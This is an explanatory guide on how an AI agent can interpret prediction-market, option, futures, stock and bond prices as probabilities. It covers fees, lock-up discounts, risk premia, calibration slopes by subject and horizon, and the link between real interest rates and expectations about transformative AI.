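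The price also reflects the chance of an unusual settlement. Some Polymarket contracts can split the dollar between the two sides. If there is a 10% chance of an even split, that chance adds 5 cents to the value of a "yes", so a price of 62 cents implies a 57% chance of a full "yes". Traders may also allow for the chance that someone corrupts the resolution.

### The spread, the last trade and fees

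The agent should next find out what kind of price it is looking at. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, notes that Kalshi conventionally uses the last trade and Polymarket uses the midpoint between the bid and the ask. Either can mislead. Suppose the tariff contract last traded at 62 cents yesterday evening, a court ruled against the government overnight, and the bid is now 51 cents and the ask 55. The last trade is out of date, so the midpoint of 53 is the better number. But a midpoint of 62 would be hardly informative if it came from a bid of 40 and an ask of 84, because the two are so far apart.

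Fees widen the range of probabilities that fit a quote. With a bid of 51 cents, an ask of 55 cents and a fee of 2 cents per contract, a trader gains by buying only if the probability is above 57%, and by selling only if it is below 49%. A trader whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to trade. The agent should therefore read the quote as a range from 49% to 57%, not as exactly 53%.

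An agent can quickly check for stale prices by adding the last traded prices of "yes" and "no", which should total about a dollar. If they are 62 and 45 cents, at least one of them is probably old.

Price differences between exchanges also indicate roughly how precise a quote is. Gebele and Matthes matched contracts among more than 100,000 events on ten exchanges from 2018 to 2025. About 6% of the events appeared on more than one exchange, and equivalent contracts differed in price by 2% to 4% on average, even in heavily traded markets and after allowing for trading costs. So an agent whose estimate differs from Kalshi's price by three points may be no further from it than Polymarket's price is.

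### Why 60 cents need not mean an average belief of 60%

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) shows that a price of 60 cents doesn't necessarily mean that traders, on average, believe the event is 60% likely, even if the quote is fresh and the spread is narrow.

In Manski's model, traders have fixed budgets, don't mind risk, and are too small to move the price individually. Their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Someone who doesn't mind risk spends the whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. If the price of a "yes" is π, a dollar buys 1/π yes contracts or 1/(1 − π) no contracts. Let s be the share of the money that belongs to traders who think the event is more likely than the price. Every yes contract needs a matching no contract, so

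s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π),

which gives s = π. At a price of 60 cents, then, traders with 60% of the money think the probability is above 60%, and the rest think it is below. The price doesn't reveal how far above or below.

The mean belief is lowest if the traders above the price are barely above it and the others think the event is impossible, which gives 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. It is highest if the traders above the price are certain of the event and the others are barely below 60%, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%. For a price of π dollars, the mean lies between π² and 2π − π². This range is much narrower when the price is near $0 or $1. At 95 cents, it runs from about 90% to just under 100%.

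Letting traders learn from the price doesn't necessarily narrow the range. Manski showed that if every trader's belief moves part of the way towards the price, nobody switches between buying and selling, so the price stays the same.

### When the price is an average belief

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which the price is exactly the mean belief. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that they care about percentage changes in their wealth, so they never bet everything unless they are certain. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q chooses the number of contracts x that maximises

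q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

The first term covers the case where the event happens and each contract gains 1 − π. The second covers the case where it doesn't and each contract loses π. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)),

where a negative x means a bet against the event. Purchases must equal sales, so the x's of all the traders add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the sum of y(q − π) must be zero as well, and therefore

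π = (sum of y × q) / (sum of y).

This is the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, it equals the unweighted mean. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) reaches the same result for traders who follow the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. The Kelly rule and logarithmic utility lead to identical bets.

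The key assumption is how much a trader's bet grows with their disagreement with the price. With logarithmic utility, a trader who disagrees twice as much bets twice as much, so the strength of each belief affects the price. Manski's traders bet all their money however small the disagreement, so a belief affects the price only through the side the trader takes. Suppose traders with 60% of the money think an event is 80% likely and the others think it is 30% likely. Both models give a price of 60 cents. If bad news then lowers the second group's estimate to 5%, the price falls to 50 cents with logarithmic traders. In Manski's model it stays at 60 cents, because the second group had already bet all its money.

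Real traders probably behave more like the logarithmic ones. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several other kinds of risk aversion and found that when beliefs spanned about ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the mean belief. The gap was always largest under Manski's assumptions. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, and 62% of people in polls expected him to win. If traders resembled the people polled, their mean belief was close to 55% under every combination of beliefs and risk aversion that Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried. An agent can usually treat a price as roughly the traders' average belief, but should be more careful when the price is near zero or a dollar, or when traders have split into two camps.

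Weighting by wealth can also improve the average over time. In the model of Beygelzimer and colleagues, when an event happens, each trader's wealth changes by a factor of q/π, the trader's probability divided by the price. In the example above, if the event happens at a price of 60 cents, the group that believed 80% goes from 60% of the money to 80%, and the group that believed 30% drops from 40% to 20%. Bayes' rule gives the same result if each group's starting share of the money is treated as the prior probability that the group is right.

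They also prove a guarantee about log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Over any series of questions, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. For a trader who began with 1%, the limit is 4.6, whether there are fifty questions or five thousand. This would be a very good reason to defer to prices if real markets were like the model, but the model has a fixed group of traders who all follow the Kelly rule, and on a real exchange people who lose their money can deposit more.

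Even an exact average of beliefs may not be the best probability. In the earlier merger case, two people each reach 70% from independent evidence, and the combined evidence supports 85%. If both are logarithmic traders and neither learns from the other, the contract trades at 70 cents. A price can therefore be too close to 50% even when nobody has made a mistake. Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that how far real prices err in this direction varies with the subject and the time horizon.

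### The discount for locked-up money

A bet that settles in two years ties up the trader's money until then. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in two years is worth 1/1.05², or about 91 cents, today. So even if everyone knows that an event won't happen, these traders won't pay more than 91 cents for the "no". Since a "yes" and a "no" together cost a dollar, the "yes" can trade near 9 cents. Below that, betting against the event earns less than 5% a year. The "yes" will stay near 9 cents only if someone wants to buy it, perhaps for fun or in the hope of reselling it.

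Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" traded at around 96 cents for months, which offered buyers a return of about 4.2% for locking up their money for most of the year. An agent that took the price at face value would have reported a 4% chance that he would return, even though the discount could have been compensation for the wait.

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes set out to measure this discount on Polymarket. They write the price as

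P = E[X] × D(τ),

where E[X] is the expected payoff and D is a discount factor that depends on the time to settlement, τ. The difficulty is that a price of 95 cents may reflect a discount, real doubt about the event, or both. They therefore looked for markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and had not suffered a large reversal later. At each horizon they used the highest of these prices to estimate D, on the reasoning that the contracts with the highest prices had the least doubt in them. Three versions of the estimate, which differ in how close to the very top price they go, implied that traders wanted an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year.

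They then tested whether dividing prices by D removed the effect of time to settlement, using about 154,000 daily prices of 90 cents or more. Before the correction, the gap between outcomes and prices grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days to settlement. The correction reduced that growth by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the version of D. It worked about as well when they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to another. But overall accuracy hardly changed, with the Brier score for prices more than 180 days from settlement improving only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. The discount explains much of why near-certain events look underpriced when settlement is far off, but most of the error in long-range prices comes from ordinary uncertainty about what will happen.

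The study probably overstates the discount somewhat. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any doubt left about the outcomes of their near-certain contracts makes the estimated discount too large. They also removed markets that later reversed, so the remaining contracts look safer in hindsight than they did to traders at the time.

Their correction doesn't work for low prices. If P = E[X] × D held for both "yes" and "no", the two prices would add up to D, or 91 cents in the two-year example. They have to add up to a dollar, because anyone on Polymarket can exchange a dollar for one of each, or the pair for a dollar, at any time. Dividing a 9-cent "yes" by 0.907 raises the estimate to 10%, but the discount is a reason to lower it. The main test covers only prices of 90 cents and above, and Gebele and Matthes describe the long-shot side as "mechanically expensive". For a long shot, the agent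 should apply the correction to the "no" price and subtract the result from one.

For prices in the middle, it helps to work out who would bother to trade. Someone who needs 5% a year buys a "yes" only if the probability is above P/D, and buys a "no" only if it is below 1 − (1 − P)/D. Anyone in between stays out. For a contract that settles in two years, the figures are:

| Price of "yes" | Probabilities at which nobody trades | Middle of that range |
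|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | 0% to 10% | 5% |
| 30 cents | 23% to 33% | 28% |
| 62 cents | 58% to 68% | 63% |
| 91 cents | 90% to 100% | 95% |

If the agent's own estimate falls inside the range, traders who agreed with it would have no reason to move the price, so the agent and the market may not disagree. The middle of the range is a reasonable guess when the agent knows nothing else, and it is always further from 50% than the price is. With only three months to go, the range for a 62-cent contract shrinks to 61.5–62.8%, which is narrow enough for the importer's agent to ignore.

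Economists had already predicted that lock-up would pull prices towards 50% from both ends. Maresca summarises Werner Antweiler's argument, which is that the cheaper side of a bet ties up less money and so offers a higher return for correcting the same error. Near a price of 20 cents, a two-cent error returns about 11% to someone who buys "yes" but only 2.5% to someone who buys "no". Traders therefore correct prices that are too low more readily than prices that are too high. Near 80 cents, the opposite is true.

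### Which exchanges pay interest

Interest on open positions shrinks the discount. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only in markets it selects. Both can change their rates, so an agent should check the current ones. A trader who wants a 5% annual return and earns 3.5% in interest gives up only about 1.5% a year, so a contract certain to pay $1 in two years is worth about 97 cents to them instead of 91.

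The discount is also smaller in some Polymarket events with several candidates, because traders can get most of their money back early. Suppose there are five candidates and a trader holds a "no" on each of the four who have no chance. At most one of the four could win, so at least three of the contracts will pay $1 each. Polymarket lets the trader exchange all four for $3 now and a "yes" on the fifth candidate. Only the last dollar stays locked up, so the two-year discount falls from 9 cents per contract to about 2.

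Maresca tested the effect of interest in a simulated market with ten AI traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws as evidence of the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. The market settled after four days in some sessions and after two years in others. The longer delay increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 6 points that an extension of Antweiler's model predicts. Paying interest removed about 83% of the increase and raised the share of wealth that traders held in the two-year market from 17% to 62%.

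The simulation keeps the traders' information the same at both horizons, which never happens in real markets. But its traders are all trying to maximise their final wealth, and none of them buy long shots for fun. On a real exchange, people who do may keep the price of a near-impossible event at 4 cents.

### The price of risk in options and futures

Probabilities from option and futures prices need a further correction, because investors pay extra for money that arrives in bad times. Suppose the stock market has a 10% chance of crashing next year, and an investor's savings will be worth $80,000 if it crashes and $105,000 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, how much is a contract that pays $1 in a crash worth to this investor?

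It is worth more than 10 cents, because the dollar arrives when the investor is poorer and needs it more. A common assumption is that an extra dollar is worth 1/W^γ to someone with wealth W, where γ measures how much they dislike risk. With γ at 2, a dollar in the crash is worth (105/80)², or 1.72, times as much as a dollar otherwise. The price is therefore

(0.10 × 1.72) / (0.10 × 1.72 + 0.90) = 0.16.

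Economists call the 16% a risk-neutral probability because someone indifferent to risk would have to believe it to find the price fair. The real-world probability is 10%. The agent can recover it by converting 16% into odds, dividing by 1.72, and converting the result back into a probability.

If the crash would instead leave the investor with $60,000, the same 10% chance would cost 25 cents. Risk-neutral probabilities therefore overstate the chance of a crash most when investors would lose the most from it. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, found this pattern in options on individual US stocks. They made a similar correction for an investor who holds the S&P 500 and used it to derive a lower bound on each stock's chance of a crash. That bound forecast crashes better than the risk-neutral probability at every horizon they tried, from one month to a year.

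The correction still leaves a wide range of probabilities, even for the index itself. In *The Physical Crash Frontier*, Zhuang (2026) calculated which probabilities of a 10% fall in the S&P 500 over about a month were consistent with the option quotes in more than a thousand weekly samples from 2013 to 2023. With γ fixed at 2, the highest probability was two to three times the lowest. Options trade at a limited number of strike prices, each with a gap between bid and ask, so many forecasts fit the same quotes. An agent should report a range here, such as "4% to 10%", rather than a single number.

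Futures have the same problem. In the earlier central bank example, the futures price implied a 40% chance of a quarter-point cut. Central banks often cut rates when the economy is in trouble, and these futures gain value when rates fall, so investors may pay extra for them as insurance. If this premium lowers the implied rate by 0.02 points, the real chance of a cut is 32%. D'Amico, who wrote on the subject for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, told MNI, a financial news service, that people should not take such quotes "at face value".

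Event contracts can include a price for risk too, and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) treats their prices as discounted, risk-neutral probabilities. The correction needed to get the actual probability depends on whether the event tends to come at a bad time for investors. In Martin and Shi's formula, the risk-neutral and actual probabilities are equal when the event is independent of the market's return, so a football result needs no correction. A contract on a recession or a banking crisis may need a large correction, and a contract on a tariff for one kind of import probably needs very little.

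Sometimes the agent should use the market price without correcting it for risk. Writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues argue in *Market-Based Probabilities* that risk-neutral probabilities are useful to policymakers because they take account of how valuable resources will be in each possible future. The importer has a more practical reason to use the uncorrected price, because it can trade at that price. At 63 cents each, 10,000 tariff contracts cost $6,300. If the tariff comes, they pay $10,000, exactly the extra cost of a late container. Waiting then costs $6,300 whatever happens, compared with $7,000 for shipping early. Even if the agent's 80% estimate is right, the importer should wait and buy the contracts, as long as it can buy enough of them at an average below 70 cents and the contract rules cover the tariff it would actually pay.

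## How reliable prices are at different horizons

An agent can correct a price for fees, lock-up and risk by reasoning about the contract and the people who trade it. Other errors show up only when someone compares thousands of past prices with the outcomes. On average, prices are about right in the last hours before an event and less reliable months ahead, but their reliability depends as much on the subject as on the horizon.

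### Prices compared with outcomes

Le compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with how the contracts settled. The main results come from Kalshi, where the trades cover 210,608 contracts from July 2021 to the end of 2025. Le divided these trades into 216 groups by subject, horizon and trade size, leaving out prices below 5 cents or above 95 and markets with fewer than ten trades. For each group, Le found the values of a and b that best fit

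log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price.

The factor b is the calibration slope. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are right on average. When b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. When b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The intercept a measures errors in one direction, such as when a type of event happens less often than prices imply, whatever the price.

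To correct a price, the agent works out the right-hand side and converts it back into a probability. These are some of the Kalshi slopes:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
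| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. If the intercept is zero, a 70-cent price therefore implies a 70% chance in the last hour and a chance of about 75% when more than a month remains.

Political prices need the largest correction. Suppose a contract trades at 70 cents a week before it settles. Its log odds are 0.847, and multiplying by a slope of 1.83 gives 1.55, or a probability of about 83%. The same calculation lowers a 30-cent contract to 17%. Both results assume an intercept of zero. With an intercept of −0.3, the 70-cent contract would come out at 78%, so an agent that applies the correction should look up both the slope and the intercept.

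Weather prices, by contrast, are too extreme close to the event. Their slope in the last hour is 0.69, so an 80-cent contract has only a 72% chance of paying out. Le suggests that traders overreact to forecasts. Sports prices are close to calibrated up to a week ahead, perhaps because scores, injuries and statistics are public, but beyond a month they are as compressed as political prices.

Le found the same patterns without the formula, by fitting a curve that only had to rise with the price. On that curve, a price of 75 cents corresponded to an 89% chance for a political event and a 69% chance for a weather event.

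### Should the importer's agent read 62 cents as 71%?

Le counts government policy as politics, so the correction seems to apply to the tariff contract. If the contract has a week left, a slope of 1.83 converts a price of 62 cents into a probability of 71%. That is just above the 70% at which the importer should ship early, so the correction would reverse the decision.

But Le's results contain several other slopes that an agent could reasonably use:

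| Source of the slope | Slope | 62 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All Kalshi politics, a week ahead | 1.83 | 71% |
| Highest slope for Kalshi contracts on the Trump administration | 1.64 | 69% |
| Average for politics on Polymarket | 1.45 | 67% |
| Kalshi politics, 2 days to a week ahead, every trade counted equally | 1.29 | 65% |
| Lowest slope for Kalshi contracts on the Trump administration | 0.54 | 57% |

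The importer gets a probability above 70% only by using the slope for all of Kalshi politics. A tariff contract is probably more like the other contracts on the administration than like those on a governor's race, where slopes ranged from 1.19 to 4.02.

Le weights each trade by its number of contracts in the main figures, so counting every trade equally lowers the slope. On Kalshi, large political trades had more compressed prices, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. This is surprising because economists usually expect large traders to know more. Le did not find a reliable difference of this kind on Polymarket.

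There are also far fewer independent observations than trades. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades concern only about 850 events, and many of those events are linked, such as the results in different states on one election night. After allowing for trades on the same event, Le found that the margins of error were about 50 times larger than if every trade were independent, and that roughly half of the variation in slopes was noise. Le's model also did badly at predicting slopes for a subject that was not in its data, so an agent with a question about drug approvals, for example, can't safely use the slope for politics or finance.

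Another reason for caution is that traders usually compete away large, predictable profits. If a 70-cent contract really has an 83% chance, a buyer can expect to make about 18% in a week, before a Kalshi fee of around 1.5 cents. Some traders may have missed profits of that size, particularly when the exchange was smaller. But favourites may also have happened to do well in the few elections that dominate the data, in which case the slope is too high for later elections. Le leaves open whether the patterns will last, and notes that both exchanges are centred on the United States.

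This correction can make a bad forecast worse, as it would have in the Wisconsin governor's race. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance on the eve of the Democratic primary in August 2026, which David Crowley won. Applying the slope of 1.48 for political contracts 12 to 24 hours ahead would have raised the forecast for Hong to 98.7% and worsened its Brier score from 0.90 to 0.97. One such upset proves little, since a 95% favourite should lose one time in twenty.

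The agent should therefore adjust the price part of the way. For the tariff contract, the 65% from counting every trade equally is a sensible estimate, and at 65% the agent should still hold the container.

### Why favourites tend to be too cheap

Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. Griffith described it at American racetracks in 1949, and researchers have since found it in many betting markets. It may arise because some people enjoy betting on longshots and others overestimate small probabilities. Traders may also fail to combine their evidence fully, as in the merger case where two people at 70% should together have reached 85%. For political contracts, Le suggests that committed supporters on both sides keep prices near the middle.

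In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), Page and Clemen model traders who dislike tying up money and so do less to correct a price when the event is far off. The model predicts that favourites become cheaper and longshots more expensive as the horizon grows. Page and Clemen confirmed this with a large set of prediction market trades, in which prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry and significantly biased further out. A trader could profit from the bias only by accepting a fairly low return on the money tied up.

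Lock-up cannot explain Le's result for politics a week ahead, though. At 5% a year, waiting a week costs a trader about a tenth of a cent on the dollar, and the gap between 70 and 83 cents is more than a hundred times that. Gebele and Matthes found that lock-up explains much more for near-certain contracts that settle a year or more away. An agent shouldn't apply both corrections in full, because Le's slopes come from uncorrected prices and already include any effect of lock-up.

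### A million questions on four platforms

A study published in *PNAS* in October 2026 seems more reassuring. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead compared about a million forecasts from Kalshi, Polymarket, the play-money market Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus with actual outcomes. The forecasts covered twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years. The main result, as Tabarrok (2026) summarizes it in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time.

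NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language summary of the study, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), reports that the platforms also overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. An agent that finds a contract on a new war at 20 cents should therefore suspect that the price is too high.

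Le measured a different kind of error. If political contracts at 70 cents pay out 83% of the time and those at 30 cents pay out 17% of the time, traders are wrong at both prices but don't overestimate or underestimate events on average. Good calibration over all subjects can also hide poor calibration in one of them. Politics made up only 3% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data, so a curve that counted every contract equally would barely change if political prices were badly wrong.

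Forecasts were already well calibrated after a quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy improved later, mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded from this that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract more modestly describes the forecasts as informative when taken together.

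A price from early in a contract's life is not necessarily a long-range forecast, since a one-day contract has only 18 hours left after a quarter of its life has passed. A forecast can also be well calibrated while containing almost no information, such as a 30% chance of rain announced every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes this objection to the study and prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

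Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate variance.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened. Discrimination measures how much those frequencies differ from the overall base rate, so the unchanging rain forecast scores zero on it. The last part is the base rate times (1 − the base rate), which is the score for always forecasting the base rate.

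Le's figures show that prices needing a large correction for miscalibration can still be more useful than prices needing none. Political prices had a miscalibration of 0.024, by far the worst of the six subjects, yet they had the best Brier score, 0.119. Sports prices had almost no miscalibration but scored 0.185. Political prices were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, with a discrimination of 0.147 against 0.063 for sports, though many political questions may simply have been easier.

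Decker finds that prediction markets are informative. They beat most of the other forecasts in his comparison, including Uppsala University's forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. They did not beat sports betting odds, which are also market prices.

Good calibration is least reassuring on long-range questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that a few days after someone creates a market that settles in a year, its price contains essentially no information beyond the base rate. Such a market can still be well calibrated, just as a forecast that gives the same average chance of rain every day can be. The price becomes informative later in the market's life, so an agent should check how long people have been trading as well as when the contract settles. If a market that settles next year opened only a few days ago, a good base rate is probably as informative as the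 price.

### Elections and economic data

Whether a price is good enough to use also depends on the agent's alternatives. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared polls with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, over the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The contracts paid in proportion to each party's share of the vote, so a price of 52 cents meant a forecast of 52% of the vote, not a 52% chance of winning. The market price was closer to the final result than 74% of the 964 polls, and prices were more accurate than polls in all five elections when forecasting more than 100 days ahead.

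This is good evidence against using a raw poll as a long-range forecast, but weaker evidence for using the market price. Erikson and Wlezien replied in the same year that a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, and that large early leads usually shrink. After they adjusted the polls for this, the polls predicted better than the market. An AI agent can make the same adjustment, so its alternative to the price is an adjusted poll. Five elections are also too few to settle the matter.

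*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a US Federal Reserve paper, compared Kalshi's prices for interest rates, inflation and unemployment with professional forecasts and financial futures. By the day of each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely was the one that happened. About five months ahead, Kalshi's errors on interest rates were similar to those of professional forecasters. Its forecasts of headline inflation were more accurate than economists' usual consensus forecast.

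Central bankers usually signal their decisions beforehand, which makes the perfect record on meeting days less impressive. The results for inflation and for the longer horizon are more useful. They suggest that an agent loses little by using Kalshi's price instead of a professional survey, and the price is available every day. They don't show that either source is very accurate five months ahead.

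### Why tomorrow's share price is hard to predict

Stock and bond prices have a much longer record than event contract prices. Eugene Fama's 1970 review of that record popularized the idea of an efficient market, in which prices fully reflect the available information. If everyone could see on Tuesday that a share would jump on Wednesday, traders would buy it on Tuesday and the jump would come a day early. The remaining price changes come from news, which nobody can predict.

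Fama also explained why nobody can test market efficiency by itself. To say that a price is wrong, a researcher needs to know the right price, which depends on the return investors require for holding the asset. Any test of efficiency is therefore also a test of an assumption about required returns. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the assumption may be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

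The required return on a share hardly matters over a day. A share that returns 7% a year on average returns about 0.03% per trading day, while its price typically moves by 1% or more. Researchers can therefore be badly wrong about the required return and still see whether a price reacted promptly to an announcement. Prices usually do react promptly, often within minutes. For an agent asked where a heavily traded share will be tomorrow, today's price is a very good central forecast, but estimating how far the share might move takes other evidence, such as option prices.

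Over ten years, the required return matters a great deal. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $2 next year, investors expect dividends to grow by 3% a year for ever, and they require a return of 7%. A standard formula gives the price:

price = next dividend / (required return − growth) = 2 / (0.07 − 0.03) = $50.

Now suppose the price rises to $66.67. Investors may have raised their growth forecast to 4%, or they may have kept it and lowered the return they require to 6%. The price may also be too high. All three explanations fit the new price, so an agent that reads the rise as a forecast of faster growth is guessing.

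### What Shiller and Campbell found

Robert Shiller looked for a way to tell whether prices move too much. In a 1981 paper he calculated what US shares would have been worth, year by year, to someone who knew all their later dividends. Call that value p*. If the actual price p is a good forecast of p*, then p* equals p plus an error that p cannot predict, and so

variance of p* = variance of p + variance of the error.

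The price should therefore vary less than p*. Shiller found that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain. He assumed that investors always require the same return, so his test was subject to the joint-hypothesis problem. Marsh and Merton also objected that managers smooth dividends, which makes p* look steadier than a company's real prospects.

John Campbell and Shiller then allowed required returns to change. In 1988 they showed that, to a close approximation,

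log(price / dividend) = constant + expected dividend growth − expected returns,

where growth and returns are sums over all future years, with later years counting for less. When prices are high compared with dividends, investors must expect fast dividend growth, low returns, or both. Historically, high prices were followed mostly by low returns. Fama and French reported in the same year that the ratio of dividends to prices explained less than 5% of the variation in monthly or quarterly returns, but often more than 25% over two to four years.

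The long-horizon evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. A century of data contains only ten separate decades, and Welch and Goyal found in 2008 that most such predictors would have done badly for an investor using them at the time. But there is fairly good evidence that an agent should expect lower returns than usual when shares are expensive, and very little evidence that it should expect faster dividend growth.

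Economists disagree about why. Shiller argues that enthusiasm pushes prices too high and they later fall back. Fama and others argue that discount rates change, because investors accept low returns when they feel safe and demand high returns in a recession, when they can least afford a loss.

For the share at $66.67, the explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Reason for the price | Dividend growth | Average return over ten years |
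|---|---|---|
| Investors correctly expect faster growth | 4% | 7% |
| Investors require a lower return | 3% | 6% |
| The price is too high and returns to its proper level in ten years | 3% | about 3.5% |

An agent forecasting the company's dividends should use 3% if the cause is either mispricing or a lower required return, and it does not need to know which. But it should not tell a user to sell merely because it expects low returns, since whether to sell depends on the cause. If the share is mispriced, its owner has a reason to sell. If investors have become more willing to take risks, the low return is what the market now offers for bearing that risk, and only someone whose attitude to risk differs from most investors' has a reason to change anything.

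Event contracts largely avoid this difficulty. They pay a fixed amount, usually within months, so a change in the required return barely moves the price. A stock price, by contrast, combines decades of dividends and required returns in a single number.

### Interest rates and the arrival of transformative AI

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument first published in 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish try to infer from bond prices investors' very long-range expectations about transformative AI, meaning AI that would either speed up economic growth enormously or, if it went wrong, kill everyone. They argue that both prospects should raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

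People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. The standard formula is

real rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone who is getting richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add 5 points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also collected data from many countries and found that higher growth expectations do go with higher long-term real rates. They argued in 2023 that real rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within about thirty years.

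The argument works much better against near-certainty than against a moderate probability. Suppose investors think there is a probability q that, well before a thirty-year bond matures, growth explodes or humanity dies out. In that case the bond's final payment is worth almost nothing to them today. The bond therefore loses a fraction q of its value, which raises its yearly yield by about

−ln(1 − q) / 30.

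| Probability of transformation | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

If investors put a 90% probability on transformative AI, the effect on real interest rates would be obvious. A 20% probability would raise rates by less than a percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily cause a rise of that size or hide one. So even if the theory is entirely right, real rates can be low while investors take transformative AI quite seriously.

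The theory may also be wrong about how people would react. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or who think only owners of capital will benefit from the boom, may save more rather than less, which would push rates down. But companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up even if nobody expects growth of 30% a year.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and finds that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. That is possible if investors had feared or hoped for something more dramatic. The standard model may also leave out the main way AI news affects bonds, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again.

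Investors may also be wrong about future growth. Someone who was sure that growth would explode in twenty years could bet against long-term bonds, but would have to pay to hold the position until other investors came to agree. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that this need not take twenty years. A rise of one percentage point in the real rate cuts the value of a thirty-year bond with a single final payment by about 26%, so an investor who is only five years ahead of the others can make a large profit. That is a fair reply for an investor who expects opinion to change soon, but it is much weaker if the first convincing evidence will arrive just before growth explodes.

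An agent asked when transformative AI will arrive can use low real interest rates as evidence that investors as a group don't think it is nearly certain to arrive before the bonds mature. The agent should not use these rates to choose between a 5% and a 25% chance, and it should give more weight to direct evidence about the technology.

### Default trust by horizon

These defaults assume a heavily traded contract that matches the agent's question, and an agent with no private evidence.

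| Horizon | Evidence | Default trust in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a day | Le's slopes mostly between 0.8 and 1.1 outside politics; Kalshi's record on interest-rate decisions | High. Move weather prices towards 50%. |
| A day to a week | Slopes of 0.8 to 1.2 outside politics, and 1.5 to 1.8 in politics | High outside politics. Move political prices modestly away from 50%. |
| A week to a month | Slopes of 1.1 to 1.4 outside politics, and 1.8 in politics | Fairly high, with a small move away from 50% in most subjects and a larger one in politics. |
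| A month to a year | Average slope of 1.32 beyond a month; Page and Clemen on time to expiry; Kalshi level with professional forecasters on interest rates | Moderate. Correct the price and compare it with a base rate or an adjusted poll. |
| Over a year | Little information in new Manifold markets; larger lock-up discounts | Low for a new market, where the base rate is a better start. Moderate for one with a long trading history. |
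| A share price over the next few days | Returns almost impossible to predict | High as a central forecast. |
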